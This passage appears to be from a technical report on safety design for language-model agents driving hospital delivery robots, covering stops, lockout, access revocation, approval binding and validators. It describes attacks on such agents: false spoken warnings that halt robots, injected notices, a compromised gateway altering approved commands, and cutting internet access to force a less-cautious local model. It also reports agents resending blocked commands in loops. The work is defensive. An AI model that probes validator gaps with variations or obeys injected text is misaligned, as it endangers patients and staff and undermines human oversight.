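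For industrial robots, ISO 10218-1:2025 distinguishes the emergency stop, which a person triggers, from the protective stop, which a safety device such as a laser scanner can trigger. After a protective stop, the robot may be allowed to continue automatically once the person the device detected has left the area. RCAN's *ISO 10218-1:2025 Alignment* (2026) blurs this distinction by comparing RCAN's safety messages with the emergency stop in one passage and requiring them to trigger the protective stop in another. An installer who follows the second passage has to make sure the robot doesn't restart by itself after a nurse presses "stop" on a screen.

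### Isolation for maintenance

A stopped motor may still have live wires. Rockwell Automation's *Stop Category 0 via the M100 Electronic Motor Starter* uses a function called safe torque off, which prevents the motor from turning but does not disconnect the equipment from its power supply. This is enough to protect someone in the robot's path, but a person reaching inside the robot could still get an electric shock.

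The US rule for this second case is 29 CFR 1910.147, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued in 1989. According to eCFR's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2014), the rule covers servicing and maintenance in which a machine could injure workers by starting unexpectedly or releasing stored energy. The rule doesn't normally apply to a nurse who takes a package from a working robot. Portland Community College's *Chapter 10* (2019) defines a lockout device as one that uses a positive means, such as a key or combination lock, to hold the isolating switch in the safe position. ISHN's *Isolating hazardous energy with maintenance procedures* warns that a simple on/off switch may turn off the power without isolating the machine.

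The delivery robot runs mainly on its onboard battery, so unplugging the charger leaves it powered. The technician has to lock off the battery and then try to start the robot to confirm that it has no power. A "maintenance mode" that an agent can switch on with a tool call would not satisfy the lockout rule, because another tool call could switch it off.

### Why the stop must bypass the agent

Cardenas and colleagues measured how long the models in ROSClaw took to respond. The mean was 1.3 to 2.3 seconds per turn, depending on the model, and 95 per cent of turns took no more than 3.8 seconds. At the speed limit of 1.0 metre per second, the robot travels this far before each kind of reaction begins:

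| Route | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated controller for reactive behaviour | Under 0.1 s | Under 0.1 m |
| RCAN's network stop, at its maximum response time | 0.5 s | 0.5 m |
| The agent, in an average turn | 1.3–2.3 s | 1.3–2.3 m |
| The agent, in a slow turn | Up to 3.8 s | Up to 3.8 m |

The robot then still has to brake. With a reaction time *t*, a speed *v* and a deceleration *a*, the total distance is

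d = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 1.0 metre per second and a deceleration of 1.0 metre per second squared, braking adds half a metre to every row. The agent's figures are also optimistic, because if a patient steps into the corridor just after a turn has begun, the images the model is processing don't show her. The agent has to finish that turn and complete another, by which time the robot may have covered 2.6 to 4.6 metres.

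A faster model would shorten these distances, but the stop would still depend on how the model interprets the situation. ROSClaw's stop therefore works without the agent. OpenCastor's *Safety & Protocol 66* likewise warns that the computer running the agent is not the safety boundary, and that no safety claim can be made for a robot without a separate enforcing gateway.

Leaving the agent out of a stop doesn't by itself make the stop reliable enough. Engineers grade safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously, using performance levels from a to e. RCAN's *SIL / PLe Safety Integrity Declarations* states that following RCAN does not make a robot safety-rated. For a hazard that requires level d or e, the robot needs hardware interlocks in addition to RCAN's software stop.

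Such a stop can still travel over a network. Universal Robots' *PROFIsafe* describes a connection, designed as a safety function, that lets a safety controller trigger an emergency stop on a robot arm without separate wires and meets the requirements of level d. An ordinary wireless link carrying a message marked "urgent" offers no comparable assurance.

### Local safety and a lost connection

RCAN's first safety rule is that local safety always takes precedence, so no remote command may bypass the robot's own safety checks or release its emergency stop. The rule applies to every role, so even an owner cannot order an exception. Under RCAN's *Safety Conformance*, neither a model's command nor a configuration change can override the rule. If someone sends "go forward" to a whole fleet, a robot in emergency stop must acknowledge the message and stay where it is.

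This rule limits what a compromised agent can do, but it preserves only the checks the robot runs locally. A robot without a laser scanner has no local obstacle check to preserve.

Under the second rule, RCAN requires a safe stop within one "latency budget" of losing the network. Its sample configuration sets that budget to 3,000 milliseconds, so a robot moving at 1.0 metre per second could drive three metres before it starts to brake. The setting is listed among the language model's options, and an engineer who raises it to accommodate a slower model may not realise that this also lets the robot drive further after losing contact. A hospital should set the time allowed for the model separately from the time allowed before a safe stop.

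RCAN's page on ISO 10218-1:2025 describes the rule differently, with the robot stopping if the connection is lost for longer than the maximum session length, which is eight hours for an owner. The first version is clearly the one to build, because the second gives no useful protection if the robot can keep driving for a whole shift without contact.

A robot can also lose the internet while its local connection keeps working. RCAN then requires the software to switch automatically from a cloud model to one that runs locally. This keeps the robot useful, but models differ greatly in which dangerous orders they refuse. An attacker who cuts the hospital's internet connection may therefore be able to replace the cloud model with one that refuses fewer of them. It would be safer for the robot to finish or cancel its current movement and ask a person before the new model takes over.

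### Suspending an agent's access

An administrator who distrusts a sender can withdraw its right to command. Version 1.5 of RCAN, which RCAN (2026) now lists as archived, introduced two ways to do this for a robot, suspension and revocation. Suspension is temporary and revocation is permanent, according to RRF's *Revocation & Key API*, the documentation for the planned robot registry. Other robots must refuse commands from a suspended or revoked robot but still accept an emergency stop from it.

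A revocation takes time to spread. Under RCAN's *Robot Identity Revocation*, the registry broadcasts it to all the robots it can reach. A robot that misses the broadcast may rely on a stored status for an hour, and for up to another hour if it then can't reach the registry. An agent that sends 20 to 60 commands a minute through a revoked robot could send 2,400 to 7,200 in those two hours.

After the second hour, the robot enters a quarantine in which it accepts commands only from senders that share its network and owner. This blocks outside senders, but it would not block the hospital's own pharmacy arm if that were the compromised sender, because the arm meets both conditions.

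These rules cover revoking robots, not agents. An agent may have its own login or use a nurse's. If it uses a nurse's, the hospital can't lock out the agent without also locking out the nurse, which is a good reason to give every agent a separate identity.

Withdrawing an agent's access may have no immediate effect, even if the agent has a separate login. RCAN's *Offline Operation Mode* lists what a robot checks in a login token when it can't reach the registry: the signature, the expiry time and whether the token is meant for this robot. The list doesn't include whether anyone has withdrawn the login, so a token issued for two hours could remain usable for two hours. Replacing keys is no quicker, because RCAN's *Key Lifecycle and Rotation* provides a grace period so that operators can change keys without interrupting active sessions.

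Schrock (2026) observes in *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* that engineers are defining permissions for agents faster than ways to retract them. His draft proposes a signed statement that a particular permission is revoked, which a robot could verify without contacting a registry. A technician could carry it to a robot in the basement. But an attacker who controls the network can withhold the statement, so short-lived permissions remain safer. If a permission lasts five minutes, the hospital can lock out an agent within five minutes by not renewing it.

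Whichever method the hospital uses, it also has to cancel the agent's active goal and delete any commands still waiting.

### Agents that repeat blocked commands

An agent can get stuck in a loop when ROSClaw's validator blocks a command. The model is supposed to change its plan, but sometimes it sends the same command again. Cardenas and colleagues attribute 19 per cent of all failed tasks to such loops. The share was 4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 31 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. ROSClaw had no automatic limit on repeated attempts, but Cardenas and colleagues plan to add one. Once the limit is reached, the robot would switch to another behaviour or make an emergency stop.

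A validator with fixed rules blocks an exact repeat of a rejected command every time, so the repeat is not dangerous in itself. It does waste time, and it shows that the agent has lost track of its task. Variations are a greater risk, because each one is another chance to find a gap in the rules. A limit on attempts reduces those chances and is easy to add to any validator.

The ROSClaw data give some idea of where to set the limit. Prompts with at least one blocked call averaged 2.0 blocked calls for GPT-5.2 and 2.8 for Llama. A limit of about five blocked calls would leave an average run undisturbed and still end a loop within seconds. Those prompts were adversarial, so a hospital should check the limit against its own deliveries.

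A limit also gives an attacker a new way to stop the service. If a notice on the wall can make the agent propose five forbidden destinations, an attacker can use one to get the agent suspended. The suspension should therefore cover only the current order, not every delivery in the building. Blocks caused by a temporary obstacle should not count toward the limit, or a trolley left in a doorway could also get the agent suspended.

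An emergency stop is usually too strong a response to repeated blocks. The validator has already prevented the movement, and a latched stop would force someone to walk to the robot. A better response is to cancel the goal, notify a person and refuse further commands under that order until that person lifts the suspension.

### False warnings

An attacker can also halt a robot without using its stop function or changing its access rights. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (April 2026), Steinberg and Gal tested what happens when a simulated household robot's microphone picks up a short, plausible but false safety warning. At each step, a model chose an action based on a picture of the room, the current task, the conversation so far and a transcript of nearby speech.

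The four models were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Steinberg and Gal count seven system-prompt defences, but one is an ordinary prompt with no defence. The table shows results for the five most effective warnings, averaged over the four models. "Any disruption" also includes false alarms to people and steps in which the robot only acknowledged the warning and did no work.

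| Instruction to the model | Robot stopped | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68% | 72% |
| Act only on the registered operator's voice | 58% | 70% |
| Compare the warning with the camera image | 31% | 50% |
| Slow down and ask instead of stopping | 24% | 53% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22% | 42% |
| Ignore all audio | 12% | 41% |
| Require three consistent warnings within five seconds | 9% | 41% |

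The instruction about the operator's voice did little because the model received only text and so could not tell who was speaking. The speech software would have to recognise the voice before passing on the transcript.

The last two instructions greatly reduced stops but left the robot idle in many trials. With Qwen, the instruction to ignore audio cut stops from 84 to 10 per cent, but some disruption still occurred in 98 per cent of trials, mostly because the model kept acknowledging the warnings. Qwen often stalled even when there was no warning, so Steinberg and Gal attribute only 31.5 percentage points of the 98 per cent to the attack.

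The five warnings in the table are among the worst of the fifteen. Averaged over all fifteen warnings and all seven prompts, no model's stop rate exceeded 14 per cent. But three different warnings together stopped the robot in 79 to 98 per cent of trials, depending on the model, and the same warning given three times stopped it in 29 to 80 per cent.

Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent confirmation of an emergency. Safety engineers reason the same way about sensors, but they know the sensors are separate. A model that sees only a transcript can't tell that all three warnings come from one loudspeaker.

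More seriously, when told to ignore audio, every model responded to fewer than 7 per cent of genuine hazards, and GPT-5 Nano responded to only 0.6 per cent. None of the instructions kept the robot both working and responsive to real danger.

It is hard to see how better wording could solve this, because a true warning and a false one can consist of the same words. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is real, *H* the harm of ignoring a real one and *C* the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is right if

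p × H > (1 − p) × C

If an injury is 1,000 times as bad as a short delay, the robot should stop even when only one warning in 500 is real. An attacker can therefore use false warnings to stop the robot as often as he likes. A model that learns to ignore him will also ignore a nurse who shouts because a patient has fallen.

The remedy is to let something other than the model decide whether to stop, where possible. A temperature sensor in the motor can detect overheating, and a laser scanner can detect a person in the path, regardless of what anyone nearby says. The experiment supports this indirectly, because the models rarely stopped for reported hazards that the camera image could disprove, but stopped more often for a reported fault inside the machine, which no camera could show. Steinberg and Gal recommend hardware interlocks and checks in the speech software, but tested neither.

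Separating the operator's orders from background speech also helped. When orders arrived as text through their own channel, false warnings stopped the robot two to four times less often than when both came through the microphone. This is a reason for the hospital to take delivery orders on a screen, even if the robot can hold a conversation.

### Who may stop a robot, and who may restart it

Letting many people stop a robot leads to some false stops, but these are usually acceptable when the robot is near people. A hospital loses a few minutes when a visitor presses the button without good reason, but a visitor who sees a child's hand in the mechanism may be too late if they have to log in first. A wrong restart can injure a technician who relied on the stop, so only a few people who can see the robot should be allowed to restart it.

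RCAN applies this asymmetry even to revoked robots. A revoked robot, which may have been stolen or hacked, can still stop the others but can't release them. RCAN also forbids rate limits on safety messages. A thief with one of the hospital's robots could therefore halt the rest repeatedly, and the staff would have to disconnect that robot from the network to prevent further halts.

The rules for a robot that has lost contact with the registry are less clear. According to one passage, a stop is guaranteed only if it comes from the owner on the same network and the stored key matches. According to a table on the same page, the robot accepts a stop from any source. That is right for the button on the robot, because only someone in the room can press it, but accepting network messages from any source would let anyone who can reach the robot halt it remotely. A reasonable compromise is to accept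 remote stops only from known senders and to let anyone use the button.

Stopping can be dangerous. A robot that halts in a fire door during an evacuation blocks the way out. An arm that has pinned someone against a table will keep them pinned if it holds its position. RCAN defines its safe stop as slowing to zero and holding, which works better in an empty corridor than in either of these cases. Staff need a way to release the brakes and push the robot aside by hand, and an arm needs a way to relieve its force without a new order from the agent.

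If the reason for stopping is less urgent, such as a lost connection in a clear corridor, the robot could first drive to a nearby marked parking place. Fixed software on the robot should choose between stopping at once and parking first, because the agent may be the reason for stopping.

### Overrides in the model's context

A supervisor often wants to restrict an agent without stopping the robot, for example by closing the isolation ward to deliveries for the afternoon. If she types this instruction into the conversation, the model may misread it or give it less weight as newer messages accumulate. *Structured Authority Injection* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more durable method, which turns the instruction into a tool call with fixed fields. Software checks the call before the model receives it, then places all active instructions at the start of every prompt.

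An instruction can be a constraint, which forbids something, a priority, which makes a task more urgent, or a strategy, which sets a general approach, such as keeping the robots in different areas. If instructions conflict, constraints outrank priorities, and priorities outrank strategies. Only the supervisor's interface can call the tools that add and delete instructions, so the agent cannot do either.

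Tran and colleagues tested nine models in eight simulated scenarios, with and without the instructions. Across 71 comparisons, the share of tasks completed rose with the instructions in 18, fell in 13 and stayed the same in 40. When one task lay in a sealed room, three models went from completing nothing to completing 75 per cent of the tasks, the same share that the best models completed without the instructions. But in a scenario where several robots had to move cargo together, a model called ASI1 fell from 100 per cent to zero. Tran and colleagues excluded a further case, in which DeepSeek-R1 reached its output limit before it had assigned any robot.

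These figures measure completed tasks, not how often the models obeyed. The experiment compared the method only with giving no instruction, so it can't show whether the fixed format helped or the models simply benefited from having more information. Tran and colleagues still conclude that their method eliminates the faults of free-text instructions, though they didn't test free text.

A more basic weakness of the method as a lockout is that the agent can ignore the instruction, even though it can't delete it. A false notice captured by the camera also still enters the same prompt. The instruction takes effect only when the model next plans, so it can't stop a drive that is under way. It may also end sooner than the supervisor expects. The paper first states that a constraint stays until she lifts it, but its procedure also removes a constraint when the related task is complete. If the software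 linked the closure of the ward to one delivery, the ward could reopen when that delivery ended.

A prohibition enforced outside the model avoids the first weakness. Fixed software checks each destination against a list of closed regions and rejects the isolation ward, regardless of the model's input or reasoning. But unless the model is also told about the closure, it can discover it only by trial and error, which can lead to the loops of blocked commands seen in ROSClaw.

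The hospital's software could take a constraint from a single instruction, show it to the model and copy it into the validator's rules, because Tran and colleagues' format already has separate fields for details such as the robot and the severity. The model would then plan around a closed ward in most cases, and the validator would catch any plans that didn't. This would also work for a robot with a failing battery, but not for an instruction to "maximise coverage", which gives the validator nothing definite to check. The supervisor still depends on the model to follow that kind of instruction.

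## In what order should validation, approval and lockout act?

A validator, an approval gate and an emergency stop can each work correctly and still let a robot make a harmful movement, because a command can change, become outdated or get lost between them. Validation should come first, so that the approver does not have to review commands that fixed rules can reject. Commands that need approval should get it next, and the robot should then repeat the validation just before it moves. Lockout has to work at every point in this sequence.

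Neither RCAN nor AuthGuard-R follows quite this order. In RCAN, a command passes through eight steps: login token, role, rate limit, scan for injected text, confidence gate, human approval, log entry and dispatch to the motor software. RCAN's first safety rule puts local safety above any remote command, but the list includes no check of the robot's surroundings after the approval, so an installer has to add one. The scan covers instructions that the robot passes to its own model. It does little about a notice that has misled an agent elsewhere, because the robot receives only the agent's finished tool call.

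Chepuri and Srivastava place the authorisation check before the safety check so that the software doesn't waste time analysing commands nobody permitted. They would accept the reverse order as long as both checks pass. If an approval is missing, their algorithm returns a request for approval, and the command has to go through the whole algorithm again once someone has signed. RCAN instead holds the command and dispatches it when the approval arrives.

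### The states of a command

A command is proposed when the agent makes the tool call, and validated when it has passed both checks. It is released when it has every permission it needs but the robot hasn't started to move. It is stopped when the robot has interrupted the movement but may resume it, for instance after a person has walked past. It is locked out when one of the three kinds of lockout blocks the movement. A command ends when the robot completes it or the software discards it.

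Neither design describes a command as moving through these states. The table combines the rules of both designs, and transitions marked "derived" come from the failure analysis below.

| From | To | Condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Validated | Both checks pass | AuthGuard-R |
| Proposed | Ended | A check fails or a field is missing | AuthGuard-R |
| Validated | Released | No further approval is needed | Both designs |
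| Validated | Awaiting approval | The action needs a person's decision | Both designs |
| Awaiting approval | Released | The approval matches the exact command and is still valid | AuthGuard-R |
| Awaiting approval | Ended | The person refuses or the time runs out | RCAN, if set to block |
| Awaiting approval | Proposed | Anyone changes the command | Derived |
| Released | Executing | Both checks pass again, just before motion | Derived from AuthGuard-R's rule for execution |
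| Released | Ended | The deadline for starting passes | Derived |
| Executing | Stopped | An obstacle appears or the connection fails | RCAN for the connection; otherwise derived |
| Executing | Ended | The robot finishes or someone cancels | Derived |
| Stopped | Executing | The cause is gone, both checks pass and the approval is still valid | Derived |
| Any state before "ended" | Locked out | Someone triggers a lockout that covers the command | RCAN for the emergency stop; otherwise derived |
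| Locked out | Ended | The software discards the command | Derived |

No row leads from "locked out" back to "executing". After a lockout, the agent has to propose a new command, even for the same movement.

A changed command must also go through the checks again from the start, whoever changed it. An Internet-Draft by Sato lets a person approve a request outright, approve it with constraints, or redirect it. If a supervisor adds a detour through another corridor, the validator has to check the new route. The draft also prohibits transitions while a human decision is pending. This rule is sensible for robots because an agent that moves the robot while a supervisor is reading the request changes the situation she is judging.

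RCAN's documents are inconsistent about what happens to a low-confidence command when the gate is set to "escalate". The rules send the command to the next model up, but the conformance tests require it to be in the queue for human approval. Human approval is the better choice, since a stronger model that reads the same false notice may well make the same mistake.

### A command altered after approval

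Suppose a supervisor approves a delivery to Station 101, and a compromised program on the gateway changes the destination to Station 103 before the software releases the command. RCAN's approval message refers to the command only by its identifier, so it also matches the altered command. The signature on the original message doesn't protect against this if the robot checks it only before waiting for approval.

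RCAN already has a remedy for this problem, but uses it for changes to a robot's settings. According to RCAN's *Message Type Reference*, a message that changes these settings carries a hash of the new ones, and the robot rejects the message if the hash doesn't match. The reference's table of message types, which RCAN declares authoritative for versions 1.5 and 1.6, doesn't list the approval message.

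For the riskiest actions, Chepuri and Srivastava bind the approval to the command in the same way, with a signed hash that also covers an expiry time and a counter. Just before sending the command, the software computes the hash again from the command it is about to send. If the destination has changed, the hash is different and the approval no longer matches. The counter prevents anyone from using the approval twice.

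The hash has to cover everything that determines the movement. RCAN lets a user start a stored routine, such as a patrol script, by file name. If the hash covers only the name, someone can rewrite the file after approval without changing the hash. Map coordinates have the same weakness, because they lead to a different room if someone replaces the map. The approval should therefore include a hash of the routine and the version of the map. A routine can also contain a step that queries the language model. Nobody can approve the model's output before it exists, so any movement that depends on that output needs its own check.

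### An approval that outlives its conditions

A supervisor may approve a drive because a camera image shows an empty corridor. If the drive starts 40 seconds after the image was taken, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second can cover 56 metres in that time. The corridor may no longer be empty, even though the command is unchanged and the signature is valid.

Security engineers call this kind of fault time of check to time of use. A program checks a condition, and the condition changes before the program relies on it. In the textbook case, a program checks that a user may write to a file, and the user swaps the file for another one before the program opens it. Programmers can often close the gap by opening the file first and then checking the open file, which the user can no longer swap. A robot has no equivalent, because its software can't keep a corridor from changing after checking it.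 The software can only shorten the time between checking and moving, and keep checking while the robot moves.

An RCAN robot checks a message's age when it arrives and accepts anything up to 30 seconds old. The sample approval gate then allows another 30 seconds, so a command may be a minute old when the gate releases it, long enough for a person to walk 84 metres. Messages also have an expiry field, but RCAN's example sets it to zero, which means the message never expires.

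An approval needs both an expiry time and a second check because the robot's sensors can't detect every relevant change. The supervisor may have approved the drive because she knew that a patient was in surgery, which no sensor on the robot can confirm. Only an expiry time limits how long the robot relies on such knowledge. But a person can walk seven metres in five seconds, so even if the approval expires that quickly, the robot's sensors have to check the path again just before it moves.

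Chepuri and Srivastava include a summary of the robot's state in the approval but don't specify its contents. If the summary recorded the robot's exact position, the approval would lapse whenever the robot rolled a centimetre, but if it recorded only the ward, the approval would remain valid even after a patient stepped into the robot's path. A workable summary would contain the facts the approver relied on, such as the robot's room, its load and whether a door was closed.

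The second check also has to cover enough distance ahead of the robot. A robot that drives at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 1.1 seconds and 0.6 metres to stop. A person walking towards it covers about 1.5 metres in that time, so the robot needs at least 2.1 metres of clear space ahead. At this speed, the 35 centimetres of ROSClaw's optional guard would be too short even for stopping before a wall.

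### Commands that wait out a stop

A stop can leave approved commands waiting in a queue. On the small rover described in Texas Instruments' *RV STOP*, the stop command halts the current movement at once but leaves pending operations in the queue, and a resume command continues them. Although this is convenient for classroom use, it is dangerous for a robot in a hospital.

Suppose the delivery robot has approved commands to drive to Station 101, hand over the package and return. A nurse presses the stop because a patient's gown has caught in a wheel. A technician frees the gown, resets the stop and restarts the robot, which resumes the old commands and drives off while the technician is still kneeling beside it. This satisfies the rule for emergency stops, because the reset alone doesn't move the robot. However, nobody decides after the stop that these movements are still wanted.

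The stop should therefore discard every waiting command. Commands may be waiting in the agent's plan, the gateway, a cloud relay and the navigation software, and one may be travelling over the network, so emptying a single list is not enough. A counter on the robot solves this problem. Each emergency stop raises the counter by one, and every command carries the value that applied when the software released it. If the counter was at 17 before the stop, the robot then accepts only commands marked 18 and rejects the old ones wherever they were waiting. The robot has to keep the counter when it loses power, or old commands could become valid again after a reboot.

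CRTK, a common interface for research robots, has a simpler precaution, a paused state in which the motors still have power but the robot can't be moved until it receives an explicit command such as "resume". CRTK suggests that robots without such a state can get the same effect by rejecting motion commands in the interface. Rejecting commands is safer than storing them, as long as the agent learns of the rejection. An agent that mistakes a stopped robot's acknowledgement under RCAN for success will plan its next step from the wrong position.

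RCAN has separate commands for clearing an emergency stop and for resuming, which could serve as reset and restart. Its rules for these commands don't explicitly require both or define what happens to waiting commands. The resume command must have a recent timestamp and a new identifier, so an attacker can't restart the robot by replaying an old command. A hospital should require both commands, have someone check the area around the robot between them, and give the agent access to neither.

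### A connection that fails after release

If the connection fails just after the gateway releases a command, the gateway can't determine whether the command was lost, was delayed, or was carried out and only the reply was lost.

RCAN's *Quality of Service* handles simple repeats well, because the sender retries up to three times with the same identifier and the robot ignores copies. But an agent that gets no reply may make a new plan and send the same movement under a new identifier, which the robot can't recognise as a repeat. Repeating an order to drive to Station 101 does no harm if the robot is already there, but repeating an order to move an arm 30 centimetres forward moves it 60 centimetres in total. Designers should therefore prefer commands that name a final position, and give each one-time step in a mission a number that the robot accepts only once.

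A delayed command needs a deadline for starting, which the robot checks just before it moves. RCAN allows clocks to differ by five seconds, so a deadline of two or three seconds would be unreliable if it depended on the sender's clock. The robot can avoid this by sending the gateway a fresh number and measuring on its own clock how long a command containing that number takes to arrive.

The stop message can get lost too. Under RCAN, a robot halts as soon as it receives an emergency stop, before it confirms receipt. If the sender waits the full half second after each of its four attempts, with RCAN's pauses in between, it takes about 2.7 seconds to detect that the stop is unconfirmed. RCAN then requires a "local safety halt", which stops the sender if the sender is a robot. But if a nurse sent the stop from a tablet, the local halt doesn't stop the robot that is still moving.

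A robot that loses its connection has to detect the loss itself. RCAN's safety rules require a safe stop within one latency budget but also recommend waiting for two budgets before triggering it. With the sample budget of three seconds, a robot that follows the recommendation keeps driving at full speed for six seconds. When the connection returns, the robot should discard any released command it hasn't started.

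### What an operator beside the robot can see

An operator who commands the robot directly and watches it supplies part of these remedies without any software:

| Remedy | What watching contributes | Is the remedy still needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval tied to the exact command | She knows what she ordered and may notice the robot heading elsewhere | Her own choice replaces the separate approval, but a command sent over a network still needs protection against changes |
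| Check just before motion | She sees people in front of the robot, unless something blocks her view | Yes |
| Deadline for starting | She notices that nothing has happened, but a late start can surprise her | Yes, if the command can be delayed |
| Discarding waiting commands | Almost nothing, because a queue is invisible from outside | Yes |
| Separate reset and restart | She can look around, but may miss a colleague behind the machine | Yes |

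The operator contributes most with a hold-to-run control, which lets the robot move only while she presses it. She renews her approval for as long as she holds it, so little time passes between her check and the movement. An agent can't offer the same protection by sending a command repeatedly, because it takes seconds to react and sees only what software shows it. For movements near a patient, a hospital can have the agent propose the movement and a nurse in the room hold the button.

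### Delay and refused work

Chepuri and Srivastava recommend timing the slowest 1 and 5 per cent of the software's decisions as well as the average, because a rare long pause can disturb a robot's control even when the average pause is short.

Expiry times also cause valid requests to fail. Suppose approvers' response times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 seconds. About 22 per cent of requests would still be unanswered after 30 seconds, and 5 per cent after one minute. With 20 requests a day, the hospital would lose four or five valid requests a day under a 30-second limit. A check just before motion makes the one-minute limit easier to accept, because safety no longer depends on the approval's age alone.

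The robot's response to a failed check matters as much as the check itself. RCAN recommends that robots with depth cameras check for nearby obstacles before each motor command, which is the right time. But it then requires an emergency stop if an obstacle is within the distance limit, so a parked trolley could trigger a stop that someone has to clear by hand. Waiting and rechecking until the approval expires would be enough.

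Chepuri and Srivastava's algorithm has a related flaw because it updates the mission's record before the safety check. If that update marks a one-time step as used and a patient is blocking the doorway, the robot stays where it is, and its next attempt looks like a forbidden repeat. The software should mark the step as used only when the movement starts.

### Routes around the gate

These protections fail if the robot also accepts commands that haven't passed through the gate. The RCAN project describes its gateway as the "Mandatory exclusive path", but only the robot's wiring, keys and network rules can enforce that.

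RCAN has separate web addresses for sentences, waypoints and direct motor commands, and a stored routine can send an action directly to the motor software. Its list of checks is meant to cover everything that reaches the motors, but its approval rules refer only to commands, and remote driving has its own message type. A developer who followed the approval rules literally could leave remote driving without an approval step. Holding each joystick movement for approval would be pointless because the movement is useless a moment later. The hospital should instead approve the driving session, limit it to people and deny the agent access to this interface.

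Compatibility with older software could also let a robot's command pass as a nurse's. A robot using RCAN 1.5 treats a message in the older format as coming from a person if the message doesn't name the type of sender, and as a direct command if it has no delegation chain. A hospital that relies on delegation chains should refuse messages in that format.

A crash can also let commands bypass the gate. Chepuri and Srivastava warn that if the authorisation program fails, the controller must not execute the model's raw output instead. They recommend making the program a required part of the path to the motors, so that ordinary deliveries stop when it fails. Their proofs assume that nobody can insert a command after the checks. An engineer can test that assumption by listing every interface on the robot, including service ports and ROS 2 topics, and trying to send a harmless movement command through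 each one with the agent's own login. Every attempt that bypasses the gate should fail.
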